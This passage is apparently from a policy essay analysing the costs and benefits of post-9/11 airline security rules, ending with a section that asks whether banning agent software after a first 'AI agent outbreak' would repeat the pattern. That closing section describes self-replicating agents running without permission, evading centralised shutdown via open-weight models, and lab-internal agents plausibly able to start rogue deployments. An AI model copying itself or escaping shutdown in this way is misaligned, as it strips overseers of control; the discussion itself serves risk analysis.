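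The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021, since updated) sets the current official value of a statistical life at $14.2 million for analyses in 2025 prices, up from $9.1 million for 2012. In 2008, Stewart and Mueller used a range of $1 million to $10 million.

Using the higher value of $14.2 million per life does not change either result. The doors are worth their cost if they save three people a year. The marshals would have to save 63, more than 12 times as many as Stewart and Mueller credited them with. Adjusting the 2008 costs for inflation would raise the number they have to save.

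The 1989 ban on asbestos cost about as much per life saved as air marshals do, after adjusting for inflation, and a 1990 rule on waste from wood preserving cost even more, at nearly $7 trillion per life. By contrast, Stewart and Mueller inferred from other research that spending $5 million a year on smoke alarms would save 25 to 30 people, at least five times as many as the marshals save, for less than a hundredth of the money.

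### A bomber against 18 layers

Marshals and cockpit doors are mainly defenses against hijackers. In their 2018 study, Stewart and Mueller asked what would happen if a terrorist group, undeterred by security, tried to get a passenger with a bomb onto an American airliner. They counted 18 layers that might stop the attack, 16 from the TSA's list plus the chance that the bomb is defective and the chance that the plane survives the explosion.

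Little data was available for most security layers, so each of those estimates began as a phrase that was converted to a percentage. "Probably not" became 25 percent, and "almost certainly not" became 5 percent. Checkpoint screening was given a 30 percent chance of stopping the bomber, police and FBI work 25 percent, intelligence 15 percent, the no-fly list 5 percent, and behavior detection officers 1 percent. Air marshals also got 1 percent, because they had a 20 percent chance of being on the flight and a 5 percent chance of stopping the bomb if they were.

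The model multiplies the chances of getting past each layer. Out of 100 bombers, about 31 get aboard and 21 can try to set off their bombs. About 14 of the bombs explode, and seven planes crash. Together, the layers stop 93.1 percent of attacks. More than half of the 21 bombers fail because the bomb is faulty or the airplane withstands the blast, and the TSA can take little credit for either.

To find what each layer contributes, Stewart and Mueller removed it and recalculated the total. Without police and FBI work, about nine planes in 100 attempts would crash instead of seven, so that layer reduces the risk by 2.3 percentage points. They then compared its benefit with its cost:

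Benefit-to-cost ratio = (yearly probability of an attack × loss from a successful attack × risk reduction) ÷ yearly cost

They set the probability of an attack at 15 percent a year. This was generous, because it counted two attacks in 16 years and rounded up, even though the shoe bomber and the underwear bomber both boarded abroad. Counting only attempts to carry a bomb onto a plane in the United States gave 3.3 percent. They put the loss at $25 billion, roughly the middle of a range from $2.5 billion for the Lockerbie bombing to $50 billion for an attack with economic effects approaching those of September 11.

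The cost estimates include only the part of each measure's cost that went toward stopping bombers who had not been deterred. For police and FBI work, this was $125 million of the $500 million total. The yearly benefit of this work is 15 percent of $25 billion, multiplied by 2.3 percent, or about $86 million, which gives a benefit-to-cost ratio of 0.69.

The last column of the table, calculated from the same formula, shows the number of attempts a year at which each measure's benefits would equal its costs.

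| Measure | Cost counted (millions) | Risk reduction (percentage points) | Benefit-to-cost ratio | Attempts a year needed for a ratio of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passenger and crew resistance | $0.75 | 2.8 | 140 | 0.001 |
| Police and FBI work | $125 | 2.3 | 0.69 | 0.2 |
| Explosives-sniffing dogs | $32 | 0.37 | 0.44 | 0.35 |
| No-fly list and prescreening | $45 | 0.37 | 0.31 | 0.5 |
| Checkpoints and document checks | $900 | 3.5 | 0.15 | 1 |
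| Intelligence | $362.5 | 1.2 | 0.12 | 1.2 |
| Behavior detection officers | $50 | 0.07 | 0.05 | 3 |
| Air marshals | $105.5 | 0.07 | 0.02 | 6 |

### Why 0.69 counts as a pass

A ratio of 0.69 means that a dollar spent on police and FBI work buys 69 cents of benefit. That spending fails the usual test, which requires a ratio of at least 1, but Stewart and Mueller accepted any ratio above 0.33. They took this threshold from British workplace safety rules, which require employers to adopt a precaution unless its cost is "grossly disproportionate" to the risk. Under British guidance, costs of up to three times the benefits are commonly acceptable, and in some circumstances up to ten times.

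Whether most of the measures pass depends on the threshold. At a threshold of 1, the only ones that pass are resistance by passengers and crew, and PreCheck, which saves the TSA money. At 0.33, police work and dogs also pass, and the no-fly list narrowly fails. At 0.1, which the British guidance would allow in some cases, the no-fly list, the checkpoints and intelligence also pass. Behavior detection and air marshals fail at all three thresholds.

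The checkpoint result also depends heavily on the guess that screening stops 30 percent of bombers. The covert tests of 2015 suggested a much lower figure, at least against skilled testers, while a former chief risk officer of the TSA estimated 75 to 85 percent. If the figure were 80 percent and the other numbers stayed the same, the ratio would rise to about a third, which is Stewart and Mueller's threshold. They also suggested that using private screening companies, which a congressional report found to be 42 percent cheaper, could bring the ratio close to 0.4. But on their own figures, a 42 percent saving raises the ratio only from 0.15 to about 0.26.

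The ratios are also a poor guide to cutting several measures at once, because each risk reduction is calculated with every other layer in place. Removing police work alone adds 2.3 percentage points to the bomber's chance of success, and removing the checkpoint and document checks alone adds 3.5. Removing all of them adds about 7, because each catches some of the bombers the others miss.

### Body scanners

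*Cost-Benefit Analysis of Advanced Imaging Technology Full Body Scanners* (Stewart and Mueller, 2011) compared the costs and benefits of the 1,800 body scanners that the TSA planned to install after the underwear bomb, which would cost $1.2 billion a year.

Stewart and Mueller's assumptions favored the scanners. They assumed that existing security, faulty bombs and sturdy planes would already defeat about 90 percent of suicide bombers. A scanner could then stop the rest in three separate ways, by revealing the bomb, forcing the bomber to use a less reliable detonator, or forcing him to carry a smaller charge. If each had a 50 percent chance of working, scanners would stop seven-eighths of the remaining attacks and raise the total stopped to 98.8 percent. To allow for error, they used a risk reduction of 5 to 10 percentage points and a loss of $2 billion to $50 billion.

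This time they used a break-even analysis, which works out how likely an attack must be for a measure to be worth its cost, instead of guessing how often terrorists would attack. If scanners reduced the risk by 7.5 percentage points and an attack caused $26 billion in losses, the chance of an attack would have to be at least 61.5 percent a year for scanners to be worth their cost. When they let both numbers vary at random within their ranges, there had to be between 1.6 and 3.3 attacks a year for them to be 90 percent sure that scanners were worth the money.

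The 61.5 percent figure must refer to attacks that would succeed if there were no security at all, because the 7.5 points are measured against that baseline. Other layers of security would stop about nine in ten of those attacks. Stewart and Mueller wrote that scanners must deter or foil more than one otherwise successful attack every two years, but their formula does not require that. At $26 billion per disaster, scanners that cost $1.2 billion a year pay for themselves if they prevent one disaster every 22 years.

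That threshold is much less absurd, but I still doubt that the original plan met it. No one is known to have tried to carry a bomb onto a plane at an American airport since at least 2001. The threshold also depends heavily on how much a bombing would cost. If one cost $2.5 billion, as Lockerbie did, scanners would have to prevent one about every two years to justify their cost. The TSA later bought far fewer machines, which reduced the cost but left more passengers unscanned.

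Some early scanners used weak X-rays, which carried a tiny risk of cancer. Mueller and Stewart (2014), in *Responsible Counterterrorism Policy*, calculated the risk of a fatal cancer at about 1 in 60 million per scan, using a standard but disputed method. John Pistole, then head of the TSA, had called the cancer risk minimal and well within safety standards. Between 1999 and 2012, terrorists killed about one airline passenger for every 90 million flights taken worldwide, and Mueller and Stewart argued that by the same standard this risk was already acceptable. The comparison is not quite fair, since the terrorism figure might have been higher with less security, but the TSA never published its own comparison.

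### Guessed numbers and deterred attackers

One objection to all these studies is that their most important numbers are guesses. Stewart and Mueller do not deny this, but reply that they publish every assumption so that others can change it, and that they usually choose numbers that favor the security measure. The government's own analysis has been harder to check. Harper, Mueller and Stewart (2013) complained in their comments on the TSA's scanner rule, *Passenger Screening Using Advanced Imaging Technology*, that the agency had classified its estimate of how much the scanners reduced the risk. Mueller and Stewart also cite a National Academy of Sciences committee that found no risk analysis at the Department of Homeland Security good enough to support the department's spending decisions on terrorism.

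Even if a guess is wrong by a factor of three, air marshals would still fail the cost test and cockpit doors would still pass, at least if the threat is anything like one September 11 a decade. The same error could change the result for police work, dogs or the no-fly list, whose ratios are close to the threshold. For those measures, the studies are more useful for showing which numbers need better evidence than for deciding what to cut.

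Deterrence is a more serious problem for the 2018 study. Stewart and Mueller assumed that security measures are about as good at deterring attackers as at stopping them, so they attributed half of each measure's cost to deterrence and left that half out of the comparison. They estimated that including deterrence would raise the share of bombings prevented from 93 percent to over 98 percent. They also thought that highly visible measures such as dogs might deter more people than they had assumed.

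But when Stewart and Mueller removed the checkpoint from the model, they kept the probability of an attack at 15 percent, a figure from years when every attacker knew there was a checkpoint. If the TSA stopped searching passengers, more people would probably try. Without checkpoints, about one attempt in ten would destroy a plane in the model. At one attempt a year, the expected loss would be about $2.6 billion a year, compared with about $260 million now. Checkpoints would prevent over $2.3 billion of that loss, at a cost of the $1.75 billion a year that Stewart and Mueller attribute to protecting against bombs. Checkpoints would break even at roughly three attempts every four years.

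No one knows whether abolishing checkpoints would have that effect, but the fall in hijackings in 1973 suggests that searching everyone deters at least some people. The ratio of 0.15 is therefore weak evidence for abolishing the checkpoint, but better evidence against making it more elaborate, because a small addition to an existing search is unlikely to deter many more attackers.

Critics also say such calculations are unsuitable for terrorism because attackers can adapt. Stewart and Mueller answer that many terrorists are less clever than people assume, and they tested two adaptations in the model. When an airport worker passed the bomb to a passenger beyond the checkpoint, as on the Daallo flight, the share of attacks stopped fell from 93.1 to 88.3 percent. When the bombers tricked an innocent passenger into carrying the bomb, the share fell to 88.6 percent. But such a bomb would need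 a timer or pressure trigger, and allowing for more bomb failures raised the share to 91.2 percent. The model can therefore handle a different route to the same airplane, but these tests leave out part of the substitution problem because they don't cover an attacker who switches to a train or a shopping mall.

### Dread, catastrophe and risk aversion

People fear terrorism more than traffic accidents, so one could argue that preventing a death from terrorism is worth more. Mueller and Stewart partly accept this, citing a study for the Department of Homeland Security that put the value of a life at about $7 million in 2013 prices and suggested it might be twice as high for deaths people especially dread. Doubling today's value of $14.2 million gives $28.4 million, and the marshals would still cost more than six times that amount per life saved.

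Security theater might also have some value if it made nervous passengers feel safer. Stewart and Mueller doubt that reassurance adds much, because passengers cannot see air marshals and a body scanner may make people more anxious. The point about marshals seems right, since they work undercover.

A harder objection is that an average can hide a small chance of something far worse than September 11, and a few such events could outweigh everything else in the calculation. Mueller and Stewart agree that homeland security spending could be worthwhile if it regularly prevented nuclear attacks on cities. But they say that anyone worried about that should pay for controls on nuclear material, since most ordinary security measures would do nothing against a nuclear bomb. The same reasoning applies to airports, where the risk of a catastrophe can justify a measure only if the measure makes that catastrophe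 less likely.

Stewart and Mueller (2013), in *Terrorism Risks and Cost-Benefit Analysis of Aviation Security*, also tested very large losses from hijackings. If one hijacked plane caused a $50 billion loss, air marshals, at $1.2 billion a year, would be worth their cost only if terrorists made more than two attempts a year that would succeed without any security. If the loss were $200 billion, roughly the total for all four planes on September 11, the threshold would still be about three such attempts every five years. Both results assume that marshals reduce the risk by 1 percentage point, which Stewart and Mueller rounded up from their best estimate of 0.6. Without the rounding, the first threshold would be four attempts a year.

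All of these calculations are risk-neutral, meaning they treat a 1 percent chance of losing $50 billion as equal to a sure loss of $500 million. A risk-averse person would pay more than $500 million to avoid that chance, just as homeowners pay more for fire insurance than they expect to get back. Mueller and Stewart argue that governments should be risk-neutral because they can absorb losses that would ruin a household, and because federal budget rules call for using expected values.

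In another 2013 paper, *Aviation Security, Risk Assessment, and Risk Aversion for Public Decisionmaking*, Stewart and Mueller modeled risk-averse officials using utility theory, which gives extra weight to very large losses. They found that a very risk-averse official would be 48 percent likely to prefer keeping the marshals even if the chance of an attack were only 1 percent a year. They added that few government agencies, if any, are that risk-averse.

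This concession means that one can defend the marshals by caring enough about the worst case. But an official who fears another September 11 that much should first buy whatever protection does the most good. Stewart and Mueller estimate that secondary cockpit barriers for the whole fleet would cost about $13.5 million a year and reduce the risk by 5 percentage points. The barriers would be worth the money if terrorists attacked just once every 200 years. A program that trains volunteer pilots to carry guns cost $22 million a year and would break even at one attack every 50 years.

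Stewart and Mueller also considered putting barriers on every plane, doubling the budget for armed pilots and cutting the number of marshals by three-quarters. Together, these changes would reduce the risk by 5.8 points at a cost of about $358 million a year. Restoring the marshals to full strength would cost another $900 million a year and raise the reduction to 5.9 points. The barriers' effectiveness is as much a guess as the other estimates in these studies, but the barriers would have to perform far worse than expected for marshals to be better value.

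### The cost of waiting

The TSA's budget leaves out passengers' time. If 900 million passengers a year each spend ten minutes getting through security, they lose 150 million hours. At $30 an hour, a figure chosen only for illustration, that time is worth $4.5 billion, more than the checkpoints' yearly cost of $3.5 billion in the 2018 study. Including it would lower the checkpoints' benefit-to-cost ratio from 0.15 to about 0.07. Passengers also stood in line before 2001, so the rules made after that account for only part of the time.

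Small changes in speed can therefore be worth a great deal. Stewart and Mueller found that PreCheck reduced the TSA's screening costs by $110 million in fiscal year 2016, while the better experience for passengers was worth up to $3 billion a year. On those figures, most of the benefit went to travelers and did not appear in the agency's accounts. Shoe removal had the opposite effect, mainly by taking a minute or so of each passenger's time, which the TSA did not pay for.

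Long waits also discourage people from flying. *An assessment of the impacts of inspection time* simulated how travelers choose between flying and other transport. Airlines would have had about 32 percent of the market if inspections took about two hours, as they did just after September 11, and 49 percent if they took ten minutes. Ten minutes was hardly better than 20, so the researchers suggested that the TSA could relax its ten-minute goal. The simulation covered only a few routes, but its results fit the common experience that an unpredictable two-hour wait can ruin a short trip, while an extra ten minutes rarely does.

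### Driving because of fear

Some people who avoid flying drive instead, which is much more dangerous per mile. After September 11, they did so both because they feared another hijacking and because airports had become slower and more unpleasant. Only the road deaths caused by worse airports should count against security. Deaths caused by fear result from the attacks themselves, and visible security might even prevent some of them by reassuring people.

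Blalock, Kadiyali and Simon (2009), in *Driving fatalities after 9/11*, estimated how many people died because travelers switched to driving after the attacks. They compared road deaths before and after September 11, allowing for long-term trends, weather, road conditions and other factors. They attributed 327 deaths a month in late 2001 to travelers' response to the attacks, and as many as 2,300 deaths in total, though the effect weakened over time. Another version of their abstract gives similar figures of 344 a month and about 2,170 in total.

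The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer used a simpler method. He compared fatal crashes in the year after the attacks with the average for the same months in the previous five years, and estimated that about 1,600 people had died because they avoided flying. Bosveld's *How Terrorism Paranoia Killed 1,600 Americans in 2002* reported the figure in Discover magazine. The increase in fatal crashes extended beyond the area around New York, and depended more on how easy it was to drive, measured by the number of highways and cars in a state, than on how close people lived to the attacks.

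The two estimates are similar, though they cover somewhat different periods. Neither is exact, because road deaths vary from year to year for many reasons. The national rate of road deaths did not change noticeably in the first 20 days after the attacks, although less serious injuries increased. The estimates also cover months when fear and new airport delays occurred together, so they don't show how many people drove because of the delays.

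### Driving because of screening

An earlier study, *The Impact of Post-9/11 Airport Security Measures* (Blalock, Kadiyali and Simon, 2007), better separated the effect of the new measures from the effect of fear. It used five years of passenger figures and compared airports that introduced the measures at different times. Fear of flying affected travelers everywhere, so if passenger numbers fell only at airports that had started screening all checked bags, fear alone was unlikely to be the reason.

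They found that baggage screening reduced the number of passengers by about 6 percent overall and by about 9 percent on flights from the 50 busiest airports. Replacing private screeners at the checkpoint with federal ones had little effect. The Dish's *Beyond Junk Touching* (2010) quoted the statistician Nate Silver, who pointed out that traffic on US airlines had also dropped by about 6 percent between the last quarter of 2002 and the first quarter of 2003. This drop is weaker evidence than the comparison between airports, because travel normally falls in winter and the country was about to go to war in Iraq.

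This study is the source of a standard argument against the TSA. Schneier (2013), in *Excess Automobile Deaths as a Result of 9/11*, passed on an estimate that delays and costs from airport security lead to 500 or more extra road deaths a year, and Stewart and Mueller cited the same figure in their study of scanners. If the figure were correct and still applied, the deaths would cost $7.1 billion a year at the current value of a statistical life and would outnumber the 300 people a year whom Stewart and Mueller assumed terrorists would kill without the new security.

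I think the estimate of 500 extra road deaths is probably too high. American roads in 2002 had about 1.5 deaths per 100 million vehicle miles, so 500 deaths would require about 33 billion extra miles of driving. Airlines carried roughly 600 million passengers a year, so a 6 percent drop would be 36 million passengers. Each of them would have had to drive more than 900 extra miles alone. But the people most likely to give up flying are those on short trips, and some of them would have traveled together or stayed home.

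The figure also comes from the screening of checked bags in 2002, when the system was new and slow. Blalock and colleagues did not study shoes, liquids or body scanners, and their finding on federal screeners is not evidence that the checkpoint discouraged people from flying. Airports have since automated much of their baggage screening, so people who cite 500 deaths a year as the toll of today's TSA are applying an old result to different procedures.

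Even so, a minor rule can cause more deaths than it prevents if it leads even a very small share of passengers to drive instead of flying. Suppose a rule makes one passenger in 1,000 drive 300 miles instead of flying. With 900 million passengers a year, that adds 270 million miles of driving, which at recent accident rates would kill three or four people. A rule that saved one plane with 200 people aboard every 200 years would save an average of one person a year. Nobody has measured whether having to take off their shoes made that many passengers drive, so the TSA kept the shoe rule for 19 years without knowing whether it caused more deaths than it prevented.

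## Why rules follow the last attack, and when that is justified

The shoe rule lasted 19 years, the American limit on liquids has lasted 20, and the American ban on laptops in the cabin lasted just under four months. The size of the danger does not explain the difference. Officials still believed terrorists were working on laptop bombs when they lifted the laptop ban, but the public record contains no attempt to get a shoe bomb through an American checkpoint while the shoe rule was in force. Governments also reacted at different speeds. They banned liquids within hours of the London arrests in 2006, but had imposed no general restriction after a liquid bomb killed a passenger in 1994.

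In most cases, the rule passengers noticed concerned an object, even when a different weakness had let the attacker get that far. The September 11 hijackers relied on crews who followed a policy of cooperating with hijackers. French police questioned Reid and let him go. Analysts had a warning about Abdulmutallab and did not act on it, and an airport worker handed over the laptop used in the Daallo attack. Governments worked on several of these weaknesses, but mostly out of public view. The limit on liquids fits its plot better, because the plotters had chosen an explosive that checkpoint screening could not identify.

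### Fear and probability

In *Probability Neglect*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2002) argued that people with strong feelings about a danger focus on how bad it would be and give too little attention to how likely it is. His clearest evidence is an experiment in which two other researchers asked people what they would pay to avoid a bad outcome. To avoid losing $20, the median person would pay $1 if the chance was 1 percent and $18 if it was 99 percent. To avoid a painful but harmless electric shock, the median person would pay $7 at 1 percent and $10 at 99 percent, an increase of less than half for a chance 99 times as high.

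Sunstein also asked 83 law students what they would pay to remove a small cancer risk from drinking water. When the risk was ten times as high, the average amount rose by 173 percent with a plain description of the cancer and by 81 percent with a gruesome one. That difference was not statistically significant, and nobody in either experiment had to pay. But Sunstein cites a similar result for terrorism, in which people would pay more for flight insurance against terrorism than for flight insurance against every cause of death, which includes terrorism.

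People who neglect probability hardly consider the chance of another shoe bomb, whereas people who rely on the availability heuristic, the habit of judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind, overestimate that chance. Both groups will want protection, but the heuristic better explains why they want it for shoes in particular.

Some extra worry after an attack is reasonable. Reid showed that a man could board an airliner with a bomb in his shoes, and an official who had thought this unlikely should have raised their estimate of its likelihood. The mistake is to keep using the new estimate after years without another attempt.

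### Blame and visible action

Officials have their own reason to prepare for a repeat of the last attack, because a second shoe bomb would look like a failure to learn, while a bomb hidden somewhere new might be seen as bad luck.

McGraw, Todorov and Kunreuther (2011), in *A policy maker's dilemma*, asked 111 Princeton students how much they would blame the government for failing to stop various attacks on buildings, bridges and train stations. Later in the session, the students rated how likely terrorists were to try each one. They assigned more blame for an attack with a hijacked plane (3.5 on a 0-to-6 scale) than for one with a truck bomb (2.9), although they thought the truck bomb more likely. A student's rating of an attack's likelihood had almost no connection with how much blame that student assigned.

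When the researchers asked 60 students how the Department of Homeland Security should set its budget, 55 percent chose a more sensible principle, a balance of likelihood and consequences. About 1 percent chose preventing the attacks for which the public would most blame the department. In later experiments, stressing an attack's likelihood changed what people wanted to spend beforehand but not whom they blamed afterward. An official who follows the public's stated principle can therefore still be blamed for ignoring an unlikely attack. The study does not quite show that an attack attracts more blame because it repeats an earlier method. Hijacked planes were the method of September 11, but students also found them more upsetting than truck bombs, and the experiment cannot separate the two explanations.

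Officials can also gain credit for responding. Zeckhauser and Sunstein (2009), in *Overreaction to Fearsome Risks*, thought this made "action bias" more likely, meaning precautions whose burdens outweigh their benefits. Bueno de Mesquita (2007), in *Politics and the Suboptimal Provision of Counterterror*, modeled a government that divides its effort between visible measures against particular tactics and general measures that voters cannot observe and so cannot reward. Under electoral pressure, the government puts more effort into the visible measures than is best for society. The problem is worst when terrorists have many tactics to choose from, which is also when blocking one achieves the least.

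Although this is a mathematical model rather than a measurement, it fits August 2006, when travelers saw barrels of confiscated shampoo but not the surveillance officers who had found the plot. It fits June 2017 less well, because John Kelly replaced a very visible laptop ban with standards whose details were secret.

### Schneier's exchange with Hawley

In the July 2007 *Conversation with Kip Hawley, TSA Administrator (Part 2)*, Schneier asked Hawley when passengers could keep their shoes on. Hawley replied that shoe bombs were a current concern, not one left over from 2002. Schneier told Hawley that the shoe screening was "cover your ass" security. He argued that there were thousands of possible plots, and that the TSA searched shoes because everyone knew about Reid and would blame the agency if the same thing happened again.

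Hawley said he was in "vehement agreement" that the TSA should look beyond particular tactics. He had let scissors back on board so that officers could concentrate on bombs, and he was adding officers to watch behavior and check documents. But he thought the agency also had a duty to deal with methods terrorists were still working on, such as shoe bombs and liquid explosives.

Schneier asked why other known attack methods did not count. Chechen bombers destroyed two Russian airliners in 2004, and he said they got through security partly because different people carried the explosive and the detonator. He suggested that the TSA would take less blame for missing a method like that because fewer people had heard of it.

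Hawley answered, "Dead wrong!" He said the agency assumed that terrorists would adapt and was moving away from taking things away "annoying object by annoying object". Instead, it tried to work out what an attacker had to do to succeed and to make those steps harder. But he thought it would still be stupid not to address a method that the agency believed to be active. He said blame was nothing compared with what he and his colleagues would feel if they failed to prevent an attack.

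Hawley's idea of an active method answers the complaint about thousands of possible plots, since intelligence may show that terrorists are working on only a few of them. But he did not explain why the Chechen method was not active, and nobody outside the government could check his judgment. The behavior officers he was counting on turned out to be using methods with little scientific support. In 2009 Abdulmutallab hid a bomb under his clothes, much as Schneier had warned. The TSA had not ignored that gap, since it was already comparing two types of body scanner in 2007, but it made plans to use them on most passengers only after the attack.

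The exchange doesn't show whether the TSA kept the shoe rule because it feared blame or because it feared an active threat, since either fear would lead to the same rule. The ban on small knives is a better test because everyone remembered the knives from September 11, but by 2013 the TSA no longer thought they could bring down an airliner. An agency that cared only about blame would have kept the ban. The TSA tried to lift it and gave up after flight attendants and members of Congress objected, so at least some of the pressure to guard against the last attack came from outside the agency.

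### Why rules outlast their reasons

Hawley criticized that pressure more openly after he left office. In *Why Airport Security Is Broken* (2012), he wrote that "politics intervened at every turn" when he tried to cut the time officers spent on low-risk objects. He said the list of prohibited items had turned screening into an Easter-egg hunt. When the TSA put dummy bomb parts near lighters in test bags, officers found the lighters and missed the bomb parts. He wanted to ban only weapons that could quickly kill many people, such as guns, toxins and explosives. In a CNN article quoted in The Brooks Review's *Change the Airport Security Mindset* (2013), he proposed that the FAA make it a serious federal offense to intimidate crew or passengers with a blade, and that the TSA then allow blades on board.

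Schneier, in *Hawley Channels His Inner Schneier*, agreed with most of this but remarked that Hawley had not argued it in 2007. That remark is only partly fair, because Hawley had accepted the general point in 2007 and still defended the shoe rule and the original limit on liquids in 2012. Hawley proposed varying the checks at random so that terrorists could not plan around them, but Schneier thought this would slow the lines and terrorists would prepare for every check.

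They agreed on the politics. Schneier imagined TSA managers who allow box cutters again because the risk no longer justifies a ban. Opponents could accuse them of not taking terrorism seriously even if they were right, and being wrong would end their careers. The Dish's *The Ratchet Of Security Theater* (2010) quotes the journalist James Fallows, who compared security theater to a ratchet because politicians can add to it but cannot take it away. Mueller and Stewart quote another version of his argument, that nobody can prove a supporter of more security wrong, because the supporter can treat a quiet year as evidence that the measures worked and an attack as evidence that the country needs more of them.

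Evidence has little effect on such reasoning. Schneier pointed out in *Economist Debates* that the TSA's own list of its ten best catches of 2011 included no terrorists, but a defender can reply that the checkpoint had kept them away.

Few passengers have much reason to fight a rule. If 600 million passengers a year each spend a minute on their shoes, they lose 10 million hours together, but none of them loses enough to write to Congress about. But the laptop ban threatened to drive away the airlines' best-paying customers, and the airlines and European governments fought Kelly's plan to extend it.

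Officials do sometimes relax security rules without a public outcry. Mueller and Stewart's examples include shoe removal for passengers under 13 or over 74 and a rule that kept everyone seated for the last half hour of flights to Reagan National. They suspect that politicians overestimate the political danger. In 2007 Michael Bloomberg, then mayor of New York, told people who worried about terrorism to "get a life", and he won reelection two years later.

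Even a screening rule passed by Congress was later relaxed. After Reid's attempt, Congress banned butane lighters from planes, although Reid had used matches. According to an article quoted on David Braverman's blog, The Daily Parker, screeners at one point confiscated 30,000 lighters a day, which quadrupled the TSA's garbage. Hawley later called lighters "untouchable", but the TSA lifted the ban on ordinary ones in August 2007, while he was in charge. Officials still face a real political risk when they relax a rule. Kristi Noem faced calls to resign over the shoe policy although nobody had attacked a plane.

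### The case for guarding against a repeat

Imitators can trust a plan that has already worked. After D. B. Cooper hijacked a plane and parachuted away with the money, seventeen people copied him. Locking the rear doors in flight was a good response, even though it blocked only one method. But Dugan and colleagues found that failed hijackings did not lead to more attempts, and Reid and Abdulmutallab both failed publicly. Fear of copying is therefore a better reason to act after a successful attack than after a failed one.

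Organized groups are a greater worry than imitators, because they can work out why an attack failed and try again. Al-Qaeda's branch in Yemen went back to underwear bombs within three years. Hawley wrote that the TSA had for years received intelligence about improved shoe bombs, some with no metal. If he was right, this intelligence is the best defense of the shoe rule, though the public cannot check it. The known cases also suggest that such a rule has to cover the whole method and not just the last version, since the liquid plotters of 2006 had changed the explosive and the underwear bombers had improved their device.

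Closing the easiest route can also force attackers into plans that fail more often. How much this helps depends on how much worse the replacement is. Hawley observed that if the government bans lighters, the next bomber will use an electric trigger, which may work just as well. A hijacker who cannot get into the cockpit will have a much harder time finding an effective substitute.

### The value of reassurance

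A rule that stops no attacks may still calm people. In his 2007 essay in praise of security theater, Schneier cited tamper-resistant packaging, which drug companies introduced in the 1980s after widely reported poisonings. A poisoner with a syringe can get through the seal, but the packaging brought people's fear closer to the actual risk, which was tiny. Zeckhauser and Sunstein compare airport screening to mounted police at night, who may catch fewer criminals than squad cars but reassure the neighborhood more because people hear the hooves.

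Fear itself does harm. After September 11, some people who drove to avoid flying died in road crashes. Sunstein (2003) therefore argued in *Terrorism and Probability Neglect* that a government should reduce even unjustified fear if the benefits exceed the costs.

This argument works well for measures that are brief or impose little burden. A drug seal takes a few seconds to open, and the troops with empty guns went home. The argument is much weaker for a rule that annoys travelers for two decades. Reason quotes Yossi Sheffi of MIT calling shoe removal "a make-everybody-feel-good thing", but it also quotes John Pistole, then head of the TSA, citing a survey in which only ticket prices drew more complaints than shoe removal. People can complain about a rule and still feel safer because of it, but a daily reminder of bombs may keep people afraid. Sunstein cites research in which talking about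 a small risk made people more concerned, even when most of what they heard was reassuring.

### When a last-attack rule is justified

A rule aimed at the last attack is easiest to justify when the method is much easier than its alternatives, a repeat is likely, and the rule costs little. One formula combines the three:

Yearly benefit = attempts per year × (chance of success with the blocked method − chance of success with the next-best method) × loss from a successful attack

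Suppose terrorists would try a method once every ten years, it succeeds 30 percentage points more often than their next-best plan, and a successful attack of either kind costs $25 billion. If a rule blocks the method completely and every attacker switches to the next-best plan, the rule is worth $750 million a year. If the threat later fades to one attempt a century, the rule is worth $75 million a year. A rule that costs $200 million a year would therefore be justified at first, but not after the threat fades.

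Such a rule therefore also needs an end date or a test for removing it. Normally, an official who wants to drop a rule must sign the order and take responsibility for whatever happens next, but if the rule has an end date, the official who wants to keep it has to make the case again. Officials may renew it out of habit, so a test is better where one is possible, such as whether a scanner finds the explosive in trials. Someone outside the agency should be able to check the result. In *Harms of Post-9/11 Airline Security* (2012), Schneier complained that Hawley kept asking the public to trust the TSA. An inspector general can check secret results without publishing them.

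| Rule | Method much easier than alternatives? | Repeat likely? | Low cost? | End date or test? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blade ban | Only at first | Only at first | Fairly | No |
| Cockpit doors | Yes, for seizing the plane | Plausible | Yes | No, but little need |
| Shoe removal | Doubtful in 2006, more so later | Evidence secret | Per passenger, but not in total | Only an informal test |
| 100 ml limit | Probably | Yes, at first | Per passenger, but not in total | Not at first; now better scanners |
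| Laptop ban | Doubtful | Intelligence suggested it | No | Yes, from June 2017 |

The blade ban made sense as a stopgap until airlines had fitted the new cockpit doors in 2003. After that, it was no longer justified as a rule against hijacking, though it may still prevent stabbings. The door requirement needs no end date, because airlines paid most of the cost at the start and a hijacker who wants to fly the plane still has to get past the door.

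The case for shoe removal grew stronger with time in one respect. In 2006 a bomber could have hidden the same explosive under his clothes, where a metal detector would have missed it. Once body scanners could check the rest of the body, shoes became a better hiding place wherever the scanner could not examine them. Hawley had told Schneier that shoes would have to come off until the technology caught up with the risk. That was a reasonable test, but when Noem declared that the technology had caught up, the inspector general had not yet reported on whether it had.

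The emergency ban on liquids was expensive but justified for a few weeks. The 100 ml limit that followed was well justified while checkpoints could not identify the explosive. At checkpoints that still cannot, the limit is harder to justify after 20 years without a known second attempt at an airport, though it may have deterred some attackers.

The laptop ban had the weakest logic of the five but the clearest test for removal, because Kelly set the standards airlines had to meet to end it.

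## Would banning the tools used in a first AI agent outbreak repeat the pattern?

The laptop ban of 2017 kept one kind of device out of the cabin while officials worked on something better. A government facing a first outbreak of AI agents, models that use software and the internet to pursue a goal over many steps, could similarly ban a piece of software while it worked on a better response. An outbreak would be the spread of agents that copy themselves or keep running without permission. The copies would act through an agent tool, the software that turns a model into an agent or gives it new abilities. Once reporters named the tool, people would call for a ban on it.

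### What an outbreak would need

A model by itself can only respond to its user. To spread, it needs an agent tool to act through, a computer powerful enough to run it, and more computers to spread to. Agents could rent the additional computers with money or stolen accounts, or break into poorly secured ones.

The effect of a ban depends heavily on where the model runs. If the copies contain only the tool and its instructions, and send requests to a model on an AI company's servers, the company could stop them all by closing the accounts they use. But anyone can download an open-weight model, whose developer has published its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model). Copies that carry such a model don't depend on any company, so nobody can shut them all down from one place.

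METR, a research group that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, called this threat "rogue replication" in 2024. According to Pulse Augur's *METR researchers warn rogue AI agents could multiply and acquire resources*, METR thought authorities would probably find it impractical to shut down hidden groups of agents. It still chose to test more general abilities instead of setting a separate threshold for this danger.

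Someone could start an outbreak by launching the agents on purpose, or it could start inside an AI company. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* examined the agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally. Those agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, according to URIBurner's summary, *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)*. The companies have since built considerably stronger models.

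### How well models copy themselves in tests

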